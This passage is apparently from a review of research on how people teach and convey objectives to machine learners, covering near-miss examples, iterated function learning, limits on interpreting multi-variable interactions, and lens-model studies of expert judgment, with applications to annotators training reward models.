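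The car-price experiment gave people both advantages, since prices have only one feature and the instructions stated the limit to the dollar. Participants also knew that the robot was looking for a threshold. Of the 38 people who taught without help, 20 began with $19,000 and $19,001, about the same proportion as began at the boundary with lines. Eight of those 20 then added examples that the robot didn't need.

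Fifteen of the 38 people stopped before their examples had fixed the limit. They knew the rule perfectly, and Suh and colleagues had already excluded anyone who mislabelled a price. The robot could also represent the rule and record every example, so these 15 failed to convey the threshold only because of the cases they chose.

The participants' comments suggest that many misunderstood how the robot learned. Some entered the lowest acceptable price as well as the highest, as if the robot had to learn a range. Others thought it needed a typical acceptable price too. One person who gave the right pair also added a lower price "to show you can go down".

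Suh and colleagues found a simple remedy, which they tested on another group of 38 people. The robot accepted up to two examples and then asked its own questions until only one limit was possible. Everyone conveyed the exact limit, and half of them needed only their own two examples. Teaching took an average of 6.6 prices, compared with 14 when the robot chose every price. Showing people the ideal pair for a different limit, such as $20,000 and $20,001, also increased the proportion who taught perfectly.

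Giving fewer examples doesn't necessarily save time. In a harder version of the task, where the buyer wanted a price between $1,260 and $1,360, people who chose their own examples gave 2.8 a minute, while people who answered the robot's questions labelled 17.3 a minute. Both groups took about a minute in total. Across the tasks, though, people made more mistakes when they answered questions (4% of labels) than when they chose the examples (2.2%).

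### Rules with several conditions

Many sharp rules depend on several features at once. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz had 24 people teach a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. An object is not a house if its top piece isn't pink, its top piece isn't a triangle, or its bottom piece isn't a square. The sizes of the pieces and the colour of the square don't matter.

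The quickest way to teach this rule takes five examples. The teacher shows one house, then a second that differs in every irrelevant property, so the robot can learn which properties don't matter. Then she shows three *near misses*, each of which breaks one condition and keeps the others. If she broke two conditions at once, the robot couldn't tell which one had ruled the example out. An otherwise excellent health answer that contains a dangerous dose is also a near miss.

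Almost everyone began with a house, but only two of the 24 people ever changed all the irrelevant properties at once, and only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been. Six people narrowed the possibilities to the correct rule, but 14 ended up with a robot that classified everything correctly, because it took a majority vote among the rules it had not yet eliminated.

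Instruction helped only partly. In a second experiment with a simulated robot, eight of 20 people singled out the house rule unaided. Cakmak and Thomaz then had them teach another rule, "ice cream". They asked ten people to use as few examples as possible and explained the five-example method to the other ten. Only two people in one group and three in the other singled out the rule. But those who knew the method got the robot to classify everything correctly after about three steps on average, instead of seven. Most of them chose good positive examples but struggled with the near misses. They often kept changing the same property, for example by showing a green cone and then an orange one, instead of moving on to the next condition.

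A larger study gave clearer evidence that instruction works. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, recruited 160 people online to teach categories of cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features, such as "angry" faces, which have raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. Half the participants received step-by-step instructions, and the rest heard only that the most efficient teacher would earn extra money.

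| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Singled out the rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Share of faces the robot could classify after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

Nearly half of the instructed group still failed to single out the rule, although most reported no problems with the instructions. The 14 people who did report trouble all said it was with the near misses. They had to remember the original face, so that they changed only one feature of it, and which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute the trouble to limited memory and attention. This is better evidence of cognitive limits than the robot-arm studies provide, because people's trouble there could come from the physical difficulty of pushing an arm cleanly. Here participants only had to click on features, and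 the interface highlighted the ones that mattered.

That kind of loss is fairly easy to fix. The interface could display earlier examples so people don't have to remember them. Or the teacher could show two very different angry faces and let the robot produce the near misses, by changing one feature at a time and asking whether the face is still angry. This would take no more examples than the ideal method, and the person would do only what comes naturally.

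Vaguer advice also helped. Cakmak and Thomaz told 40 other people to show faces that were "almost" angry, without listing steps. This group did better than people with no advice but worse than those with the full instructions. Similar advice helped in two tasks with no known ideal method. When people taught a program to recognise polar bears, the advice made the program more accurate after five examples, though the uninstructed group caught up by the end. The advantage lasted when the task was to recognise a hand-drawn letter alpha.

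### Near misses in text

A *regular expression* is a pattern that a piece of text either matches or doesn't, such as "exactly five digits". In Ouyang and Frank (2017), *Pedagogical learning*, 39 people taught four such patterns to an imagined friend by writing examples. Ouyang and Frank described the patterns in plain English because most participants had no experience with regular expressions.

These people often chose negative examples that fell just outside the boundary, and many were small edits of a positive example, such as 1234 after 12345. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by at most two edits, the average set contained 3.27 groups, compared with about five expected by chance. A group usually began with a positive example. About 6.6% of the labels were wrong.

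This need not conflict with the defence of clear cases, even though a string also has many features that might matter. The theory assumes that people cannot match their examples on the irrelevant features, but here they did, because changing 12345 to 1234 holds almost everything constant except the length. Deleting a digit is easy, whereas nobody can edit a photograph of a squirrel to make the animal slightly too big to pick up. Ouyang and Frank suggest that teaching may look different when people have to select from existing examples, such as X-ray scans.

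The two studies also differ in that the people teaching text patterns received an exact rule, while those teaching graspability had to rely on their own judgment. To separate the explanations, researchers could give people an exact rule about objects they can only select and see whether they still start with clear cases.

Even well-chosen examples can mislead. When Ouyang and Frank showed the examples to other people, some concluded from strings like 12345 that the digits had to be in increasing order. Near misses can also be hard to produce. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023), 30 people taught patterns of zeros and ones to a program, and participants found negative examples mentally demanding.

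### Learners that expect to be taught

Vaithilingam and colleagues mainly tested a way to do without negative examples. An ordinary program treats every pattern that fits the examples as equally likely. Theirs also accounts for why the person chose those examples. They illustrate this with a plain cartoon face, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If someone can use only one word to pick out a face and chooses "glasses", they probably mean the face without the hat, because "hat" would have identified the face with both more clearly.

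When participants gave only positive examples, the program that reasoned this way inferred the right pattern 95% of the time, compared with 51% for the ordinary one. The method takes a lot of computation, so the experiment allowed only 350 possible patterns. Ouyang and Frank tried a similar learner on the examples from their own study. In one of its best results, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary learner, but it chose among only three patterns.

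This approach could convey a threshold with a single example. If a car buyer says $19,000 is acceptable, a robot could infer this is her limit, because a buyer with a higher limit would have named a higher price. But the inference depends on the robot's assumptions about how people teach. A buyer who likes to begin with a clear case might say $12,000 is acceptable, and the robot would then reject nearly every car she could afford. Ouyang and Frank also warn that mislabelled examples could do more damage than usual, because the learner assumes the person chose each one to be helpful.

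## Passing a curve along a chain of people

The car buyers already knew the price limit they were teaching, but other people have to learn an objective before they can pass it on. An annotator, for instance, might study a developer's sample verdicts before giving her own. If people learn some curve shapes more easily than others, part of the objective could be lost before she labels anything.

Psychologists study how people learn such shapes in experiments on *function learning*. A person sees a value of one quantity, guesses the matching value of another, and then sees the right answer. After a number of these pairs, the experimenters test the person on new values. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver in a rental car who has to learn how hard to press the pedal for a given acceleration.

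### Thirty-two chains of nine students

In 2007, Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran a function-learning experiment that worked like the game of telephone. They arranged 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. On each training trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar. Another bar then showed the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student answered 50 more without seeing the correct height, half of them with horizontal bars of new widths. Those widths and the student's answers became the next student's training pairs, though the students didn't know this. Researchers call the method *iterated learning*.

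Eight chains began with a rising straight line, eight with a falling one, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 had settled on a rising straight line, usually within a few students. Three settled on a falling line; two of these had started with one and the third with random pairs. The last chain had not settled by the ninth student, and no chain ended with the U-shape.

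### Why the chains drift

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) explains this kind of drift mathematically. In its model, all learners begin with the same expectations about which relations are likely, called a *prior*. Each learner combines the prior with the data by Bayes' rule, picks a relation at random in proportion to its updated probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Far enough down the chain, the chance that a learner holds a given relation equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

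Suppose that only two relations are possible, a rising line and a falling one, and that everyone starts out 80% sure of the rising line. The data look like the line that produced them 90% of the time and like the other line 10% of the time. The chain begins with a falling line. If the data look falling, the first learner's probability for a falling line is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.692

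A learner picks the falling line with probability 0.692 if the data look falling and 0.027 if they look rising. The chance that the first learner picks it is therefore 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027, or 63%. The second learner picks it 63% of the time if the first one did and 9% of the time otherwise, which gives 0.63 × 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.09, or 43%. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for more reliable data.

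| Chance of holding the falling line | Data look right 90% of the time | Data look right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First learner | 63% | 95% |
| Second learner | 43% | 91% |
| Ninth learner | 20% | 66% |
| In the long run | 20% | 20% |

Better data slow the drift but don't change where it ends. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, tested the prediction about speed with 135 people in 15 chains, all starting with a falling line. In five chains, people learned from only four pairs, each shown once. All five flipped to a rising line, one of them with the first person. In another five, people learned from 40 different pairs, and three of those chains still had the falling line after 11 people. Showing four pairs ten times each slowed the drift about as much as showing 40 different ones.

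The end of a chain doesn't reliably show how strong the learners' preference is. Griffiths and Kalish note that the outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable relation instead of picking at random. Suppose the data match the true relation only 60% of the time, and every learner starts out 61% sure that the line rises. Even when the data suggest a falling line, a rising line is still slightly more probable, at 51%, so every learner chooses it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes the same effect in the evolution of languages, where a mild preference can produce a universal outcome. People may also differ in their expectations, and Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) note in *When Extremists Win* that chains reveal the prior when all participants share the same one.

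### One step instead of nine

Feedback usually passes from a person to a machine once, so the loss in a single step matters more than the final result of a long chain. A single step can preserve a lot. All eight of the 2007 chains that began with a falling line passed it on at least once, although most later lost it.

The students also had to learn the relation and then express it with the slider, which are separate steps in feedback. Expressing it was probably easy. A slider can convey any curve one point at a time, and in the chains that began with a rising line, the answers followed that line almost perfectly from the first student onwards. Students with a U-shape in mind would have used the same slider, so most of the drift presumably happened during learning.

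Lucas and colleagues tabulate errors from earlier experiments that show the same pattern, but they note that the figures combine mistakes in learning with mistakes in producing an answer. In one experiment, the average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a repeating wave. If people produce answers equally well for every shape, mistakes in producing an answer account for at most 0.18 of the error on the wave, so mistakes in learning account for at least 0.50.

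*Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* (León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas, 2018) tests this more directly. The researchers showed 322 people 40 points on a straight line, a quadratic curve or a wave, then asked them to continue it for another 40. Some participants worked with bars like those in the 2007 chains. The others clicked on a scatter plot, where the earlier points either stayed on the screen or vanished. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 when the points stayed and 0.19 when they vanished. Both scatter-plot groups entered their answers the same way, so the difference must come from what they could remember. With bars, the error was also 0.19.

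Someone who already knows how close a robot may come to her body has no training points to forget, so she is more like the participants who could see all the training points. Even those participants had to work out how the curve continued, so their remaining error of 0.10 does not measure how badly people express themselves.

*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* distinguishes relations that are easier to store from relations that people tend to guess when memory fails, and suggests that a rising line may be the most likely guess. If guessing explains most of the drift, an annotator who can look up the developer's examples while she works should mostly avoid it.

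### Waves are gradual too

In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues review several decades of experiments showing that people learn a continuous relation faster than an erratic pairing of the same values. This gives some support to the idea that gradual relations are easier to learn than abrupt ones. But an erratic pairing jumps at almost every value, whereas a threshold jumps once, so the result is weak evidence about thresholds.

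People seem to find a relation easy when it is straight and rising, which is a much narrower condition than being gradual. Elsewhere in their review, Busemeyer and colleagues tentatively rank rising straight lines as the easiest to learn, followed by other rising curves, falling ones, curves that change direction and finally waves. Waves rank last although they have no jumps. León Villagrá and colleagues likewise found that the wave produced the largest errors, even when every point stayed visible.

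An S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again, is a softened threshold. Lucas and colleagues tabulate another experiment in which the average error was 0.39 for an S-curve and 0.15 for a straight line. Three other rising curves fell in between, at 0.20, 0.23 and 0.30. This is some indirect evidence that thresholds are hard to learn from separate examples. It is indirect because people must also learn how sharply an S-curve bends, while a clean step has only a position and two levels.

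Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) did test real jumps in *The Human Kernel*. They showed 40 people plots of a step function and a sawtooth, which climbs and drops repeatedly, and asked them to continue each one. The researchers sorted the step-function answers into two groups. In one, people took between 50 and 200 seconds, kept their answers within modest bounds and continued the steps. In the other, the answers swung rapidly up and down. Some of the sawtooth answers also continued the pattern reasonably well.

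So at least some people can recognise abrupt jumps and extend them, but Wilson and colleagues don't report how many succeeded and how many failed. The failed attempts were too jagged. If people had a general tendency to turn steps into slopes, as the robot does when it learns from a traced path, those attempts should have been too smooth. But the participants could see the whole plot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have learned the steps one pair at a time.

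The way people answer may also matter. Busemeyer and colleagues treat learning an abrupt mapping as a separate task, category learning, in which people typically answer with a label such as "disease present" instead of a number. A rule that is awkward to reproduce on a slider might be easy to learn as two labels.

People can also handle an irregular relation by splitting it into straight lines. Lucas and colleagues describe experiments from 2004 in which participants answered as if two overlapping straight lines had produced the data, although a single curve would have explained them. In an earlier study, firefighters learned two relations between wind, slope and the speed of a fire. They used one for ordinary forest fires and the other for "back burns", which crews light to limit later damage. A preference for straight lines therefore doesn't always reduce a relation to one line, particularly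 when a label shows which line applies.

### More training and better hints

Longer training brings people closer to the true shape. Busemeyer and colleagues report that when people start learning an S-curve, their answers correlate best with a straight line, but the correlation with the S-curve grows and eventually becomes the stronger of the two. Presenting the examples in increasing order also helps people learn U-shaped curves and waves, but it makes no difference for a rising line.

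People can need a lot of training to learn a non-linear relation. *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023) observes that the experiments in which people mastered such relations tended to repeat examples, use many of them, or train people in several blocks. Students in the 2007 chains saw 50 pairs once each, so the chains probably understate what a well-trained annotator could learn.

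Training helps less with cases outside the range people practised on. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, Byun found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge in such cases, even after learning the training function very well. An annotator might therefore apply a developer's rule correctly to answers like the samples but replace it with her own expectations for an unusual one.

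Those expectations may be reasonable. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the relations were linear, mostly with a rising slope, and only 6% were periodic. A neural network trained on these problems made larger errors on much the same shapes as people do. Its average error was 0.53 on rising lines, 0.93 on falling ones and 1.55 on waves. The language model learned from human writing, so its problems may partly reflect what people expect, although Jagadish and colleagues compared them with real datasets.

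If the preference comes from experience rather than a fixed limit on what people can hold in mind, information about the task should be able to change it, and there is good evidence that it does. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people learn best when the names of the quantities suggest the right relation. People who think they are relating price to quality expect a rising line, and they do worse if the line falls, though they gradually adjust. Telling an annotator that a rule has a cut-off might likewise help her more than another forty examples would, but this is a guess, because the experiments on names used gradual relations rather than cut-offs.

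## Interpreting interactions among four and five variables

Participants in the function-learning experiments had to relate one quantity to another, but the right verdict on a chatbot's answer can depend on interactions among several features. Suppose the health chatbot's developers want it to be warm with distressed users, except in an emergency, when a frightened parent might read the comforting words and miss the instruction to call an ambulance. The table shows how many points a warm paragraph adds.

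| | Not urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0 | 0 |
| Distressed user | +1 | −1 |

If the four situations are equally common, a warm paragraph adds nothing on average, so someone who considered warmth alone would conclude that it doesn't matter. Considering distress as well doesn't help, because the gain and the loss among distressed users cancel out. Someone who considered only warmth and urgency would conclude that a warm paragraph adds half a point for ordinary questions and subtracts half a point for urgent ones, which is wrong in all four situations. The pattern is a three-way interaction because it appears only when all three variables are considered together. A fourth variable would double the table to eight cells, and a fifth would double it to 16.

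### Thirty people who were used to such data

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many interacting variables people can interpret. They recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic and a description that the participant had to complete to match the graph. A description might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Further variables changed the pattern again. Each variable had two values.

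Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. Their confidence also fell. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants said things like "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems.

More reading alone doesn't explain why participants did worse on four-way interactions. The researchers compared a four-way interaction, which takes 16 bars, with a pair of three-way interactions, which take eight bars each, and kept the amount of text as equal as they could.

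### What counts towards the limit

The theory behind the experiment is that a problem's difficulty depends on its *relational complexity*, the number of variables a person has to relate in a single step. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, use the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, a person relates two variables, the money and the restaurant. If an important occasion also makes her spend more, particularly when she has plenty of money, she relates three. If hunger also makes her extravagant unless she is really poor, she relates four.

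They argue that most people can relate about four things at once. As part of their evidence, they asked academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction each could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way.

The 1998 and 2005 papers seem to count variables differently. The 1998 paper includes the outcome (the restaurant) among the four, which puts the limit at three-way interactions. The 2005 paper puts it at four-way interactions, using descriptions worded so that people could treat a preference, such as fresh over frozen, as a single thing. The results are compatible if people can manage three-way interactions but find four-way ones a strain. Still, "four" is better treated as a rough figure, and the 1998 paper calls the limit soft.

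Relational complexity counts only the variables that a person must consider together. Someone adding up ten separate merits can take them one at a time and keep a running total. Relational complexity also doesn't measure how hard each variable is to recognise. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, calls that difficulty *operand complexity*. For example, an annotator may struggle to tell whether a user is distressed even if the rule about distressed users is simple.

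### Steps and chunks

People can get around the limit by breaking a problem into steps, which Halford and colleagues call *segmentation*. The rule about warmth becomes easy when split into two questions. The first is whether the message is urgent. If it is, the reply should leave out the warm paragraph. If it isn't, the second question is whether the user is distressed, and if so, the reply should include the paragraph.

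People can also treat several variables as one, called *chunking*. The developers could define a user who "needs comfort" as one who is distressed but not in an emergency, and warmth would then depend on a single variable. But while people use the chunk, they can't access the relations inside it. Halford and colleagues give the example of speed, which a driver can read from a dial without thinking about distance or time. She can't tell from the dial how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in half the time. Similarly, an annotator who has learned to spot users who need comfort might not know what to do when an emergency has just passed.

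Both methods take preparation. People learn chunks through experience, and they may have to understand the whole problem before they can divide it into steps. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics of the 1998 paper, illustrates this with a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people can solve the same problem in numbers, x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, by steps they already know. The version with days is much harder because they have to work out the steps themselves.

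If neither method is available, people may work on a simpler version of the problem. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three variables and analysing it two variables at a time, which recovers most of the pattern but misses the three-way interaction. An annotator who did this would still judge most answers sensibly, so the developers might not notice the omission. She would mainly misjudge unusual combinations, such as a distressed parent in an emergency.

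### Graphs, wording and other objections

The participants in the 2005 study had to read a graph and complete a sentence, and either task could have caused part of the difficulty. The type of graph matters. Ali, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield, recorded people thinking aloud as they interpreted graphs of three variables. A significant proportion of those with line graphs misread them or couldn't interpret them at all, but nobody made these errors with bar graphs. In Ali's thesis, students who used a redesigned line graph did as well as those who used bar graphs. The 2005 study used bar graphs, which probably helped its participants.

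Other formats don't make interactions easy either. Hood, Graber and Brase (2020), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, gave 128 undergraduates a short tutorial and asked them to identify patterns in four kinds of graph, including a three-dimensional one that they could rotate. Each question had four possible answers, so the chance of guessing correctly was 25%. According to the fitted model, an average student correctly identified an interaction 26% to 35% of the time, depending on the graph, when it was the only effect present. For variables that had only separate effects, the range was 33% to 59%. The students did badly even though these interactions involved only two variables and an outcome, which made them far simpler than those in the 2005 study. However, some students may not have understood what an interaction was, whereas the academics in the 2005 study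 already knew.

Neither Ali nor Hood and colleagues tested four or five interacting variables. Displays become more awkward as variables are added. *Integrating decision trees with ANOVA for enhanced interaction visualisations* (2026) notes that the usual solution is to spread an interaction over several panels, each showing only part of it. Matching the number of bars controls for the size of the display, but not for the effort readers need to connect the panels.

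The wording is harder to rule out as a cause. Describing a four-way interaction required nesting differences four levels deep, and people struggle with nested language on any subject. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." They attribute its difficulty to the same limit on relating several things at once, so trouble with the wording may result from that limit rather than being a separate cause. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by asking people to apply a four-way rule to individual cases instead of describing it.

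The psychologist Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation are "theoretical loopholes" in the theory. If someone copes with six variables, the theory's defenders can always say that she chunked them. They replied that any such claim needs an independently tested account of how people do the task. The objection is also less serious for the 2005 study, which used invented data, because participants had no ready-made chunks for those patterns.

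Two other psychologists, Chalmers and McGonigle, asked why people would relate so many things at once when working in steps takes less effort. According to the reply, people do work in steps whenever they can, but interactions limit how far they can do so. Researchers who use ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, explained the difficulty without a special limit at four. In their model, a fixed amount of mental activation is spread more thinly as a person considers more things, so performance gradually gets worse. The 2005 results don't clearly favour either explanation, and under both, an annotator should make more mistakes as more features interact.

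### Attributes that people don't look at

A person can relate features to one another only if she has noticed them. Economists study this in *discrete choice experiments*, in which people repeatedly choose between options described by several attributes, such as price and side effects. Analysts then use the choices to estimate how much each attribute matters, much as developers fit a reward model to comparison labels.

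In *Lost in the crowd?*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) tracked the eye movements of 32 people, mostly university staff, as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. The number of attributes ranged from three to eight. Half the participants saw the simplest questions first, and the other half saw them last.

The table shows the share of participants who looked at every attribute of at least one medicine. This share would fall on longer lists even if the chance of missing any given attribute stayed the same, because there are more attributes to miss. The last column therefore shows the share expected if that chance had stayed at its level for three attributes.

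| Attributes | Looked at every one | Expected if the chance of a miss stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 4 | 89% | 92% |
| 5 | 63% | 90% |
| 6 | 56% | 88% |
| 8 | 52% | 84% |

People therefore skipped a larger proportion of the attributes when there were more of them. But the sharp drop between four and five attributes came when realistic product labels first appeared on the screen, so crowding may explain part of it. The added attributes may also have seemed less important.

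Skipping an attribute can be reasonable, since people may decide from its name that the details won't change their choice. But most participants said afterwards that every attribute was potentially relevant. On average, 16% of participants never looked at the price when there was one. Only ten of the 32 were fully consistent in how much they skipped, so an analyst can't assume that someone who ignored an attribute once will always ignore it.

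Most choice experiments don't track eye movements, so analysts need other ways to detect ignored attributes. They can ask people afterwards, but the answers depend on how they conduct the survey. *Mode and Frame Matter* hypothesized that if people ignore attributes because they aren't engaged, trained interviewers should reduce the problem. Instead, members of an online panel were more likely to report considering every attribute than people interviewed in person. Among those who reported ignoring at least one attribute, the share who ignored cost ranged from about 11% in the online panel to 24% in another group.

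Analysts can also look for signs in the choices themselves that respondents ignored an attribute. They fit a statistical model that divides respondents into groups, some of which give certain attributes a weight of exactly zero, and estimate the size of each group. It is hard to tell someone who ignored an attribute from someone who considered it and cared very little. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* found much less ignoring when the model also allowed people to differ in how much they cared, although some remained. The distinction matters because a low weight is part of a person's objective, whereas an attribute she overlooked might matter to her a great deal.

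Repeating a question can show whether people choose consistently. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, the options had eight attributes, and only 57.9% of choices were the same when the question was repeated. If the two treatment options were about equally popular, random choices would have matched about 45% of the time. But the study had no version with fewer attributes, so it doesn't show that the number of attributes caused the inconsistency.

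Designers often respond by shortening the list of attributes. *Preferences for TB treatment and support delivery models* cut 18 candidate attributes to six, partly to stop people from ignoring some of them. It is easier for people to consider all six, but their choices then convey nothing about the other 12.

### Forty-five pairs and 120 triples

If the objective is a weighted sum, a person can weigh ten features without running into the four-variable limit, because she can consider them one at a time. The main danger is that she skips some. Interactions can also be skipped, but they are subject to the four-variable limit too, and there are many more possible interactions than features. Ten features form (10 × 9)/2 = 45 pairs and (10 × 9 × 8)/6 = 120 groups of three. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but developers may not know in advance which ones do.

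An annotator doesn't have to think about all 165. When she sees an answer to a distressed parent in an emergency, she only has to recognise that the comforting paragraph gets in the way. The participants in the 2005 study had a harder task because they had to interpret a whole pattern at once, which is more like writing a general rule or checking one that a machine has learned. Their failure on five-way interactions therefore doesn't show that people leave such interactions out when they judge one case at a time.

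The machine, however, has to reconstruct the whole pattern from separate verdicts, which takes many cases even if the judge is excellent. Suppose an annotator scores answers with some random error, and the features vary independently, with each present in half the answers. The machine estimates the effect of warmth as the average score of answers with it minus the average score of answers without it. To estimate how warmth interacts with distress, it subtracts the effect of warmth when distress is absent from the effect when distress is present, and each of these effects comes from only half the cases. This doubles the typical error, so the machine needs four times as many cases for the same precision. Estimating a three-way interaction doubles the error again. If 100 cases are enough to measure the effect of warmth, it takes 400 to measure a two-way interaction equally precisely and 1,600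 to measure a three-way one.

The developers can use the same 1,600 cases to test all 120 groups of three, because every answer has a value on every feature. But if they used the usual 5% test for statistical significance, about six of the 120 interactions would appear real by chance even if none were.

Real conversations are also much less balanced than this. If one user in ten is distressed, one message in ten is urgent and the two are unrelated, only about 16 of 1,600 randomly chosen conversations will have both. Developers can deliberately collect more of these conversations, and asking the annotator about urgency and distress separately might help her notice both. Both limits also make it harder to interpret studies in which experts' judgments seem to fit a weighted sum. An interaction may be missing from the fitted formula because the experts didn't use it or because the researchers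 had too few cases to detect it.

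## Expert judgments that fit a weighted sum

Since the 1950s, psychologists have fitted weighted sums to the judgments of doctors, loan officers, weather forecasters and other experts. The sums usually predict the judgments well, although experts often say they use rules and combinations of clues. If the experts are mistaken about how they judge, a machine that learns a weighted sum from their feedback loses very little. But if they are right, a weighted sum can match most of an expert's judgments without capturing the rules behind them.

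### Capturing a judge's policy

In a method psychologists call *policy capturing*, a researcher collects one person's judgments of many cases and records the *cues* in each case, the pieces of information the person could use (an engineer would call them features). The researcher then finds the weights that best predict the judgments from the cues. An engineer who fits a linear reward function to an annotator's ratings is doing the same thing.

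Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, illustrate the steps with a postal survey of 81 British judges, who made bail decisions in 41 invented cases. The cases varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven cases were repeats, included to check whether a judge decided the same way twice. The researchers held back another seven to test the formulas, which left 27 for fitting. Nine weights can be estimated from 27 cases, though not very precisely, but nine cues also form 36 pairs, which is too many to estimate an interaction for each.

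In an early use of the method, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's estimates for half the patients and used it to predict the estimates for the other half. The median correlation between the predictions and the estimates was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The clinicians' estimates correlated much less strongly with the patients' scores on an IQ test, with a median of 0.47.

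### The lens model

Hammond analysed such data with the *lens model*, which another psychologist, Egon Brunswik, had developed to study perception. In diagrams of the model, lines fan out from the truth to the cues and come together again at the person's judgment, like light passing through a lens. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the truth, such as a patient's IQ score, and the other predicts the person's judgments. An equation then splits the person's accuracy into parts:

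accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, calculated the averages below from 259 tasks in 78 papers.

| Term | Meaning | All tasks | Tasks with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correlation between the judgments and the truth | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Re | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.79 | 0.74 |
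| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| G | How closely the two weighted sums agree | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| C | How closely the leftovers agree, meaning whatever the two sums fail to predict | 0.05 | 0.17 |

These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Dhami and Mumpower give its average accuracy as 0.56, almost the same as in the working paper, so the other averages probably changed little too.

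With the average values for all tasks, the equation's G term is 0.51 and its C term is 0.02. For experts, they are 0.42 and 0.06. So nearly all of people's accuracy comes from the part of their judgment that a weighted sum can reproduce.

A low C doesn't show that judges hardly use rules or interactions. C rises only if the leftover part of the judgments matches the leftover part of the truth, so a judge who consistently applies an elaborate but useless rule would have a C of zero. Karelaia and Hogarth also assumed that C was zero for the many papers that gave no value for it. A high C doesn't prove that judges combine cues either, because they may have used information that the researchers left out of the formula. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them.

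The averages also describe students better than professionals. Only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts, and about four-fifths took place in a laboratory.

### What the sum leaves out

Rs is the only term in the equation that applies to an annotator's preferences, because there is no separate truth to compare them with. Its average of 0.80 means that a weighted sum accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variation in people's judgments. The other 36% could come from rules, interactions, unlisted cues or inconsistency.

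Inconsistency explains much of what a weighted sum misses in experts' judgments. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. No formula can predict the part of a judgment that changes between occasions. When they corrected for this, the fit for experts rose from 0.83 to 0.92, which leaves about 15% of the variation unexplained. The correction is rough because they had to assume a level of consistency for several fields.

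For someone forecasting an outcome, the missing 15% may not matter. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that replacing judges with weighted sums fitted to their own judgments tends to make forecasts more accurate, because a formula applies the same weights every time. In the 2007 working paper, the sums had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people. Among experts, the difference was much smaller (0.51 for the sums and 0.49 for the experts), perhaps because experts know useful things that the sums leave out.

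Conveying an objective is different, because the formula has to match the person's own policy. If an annotator has a firm rule and the formula turns it into a tradeoff, the result is wrong, however consistent it is.

### A pass-or-fail rule that looks like a weighted sum

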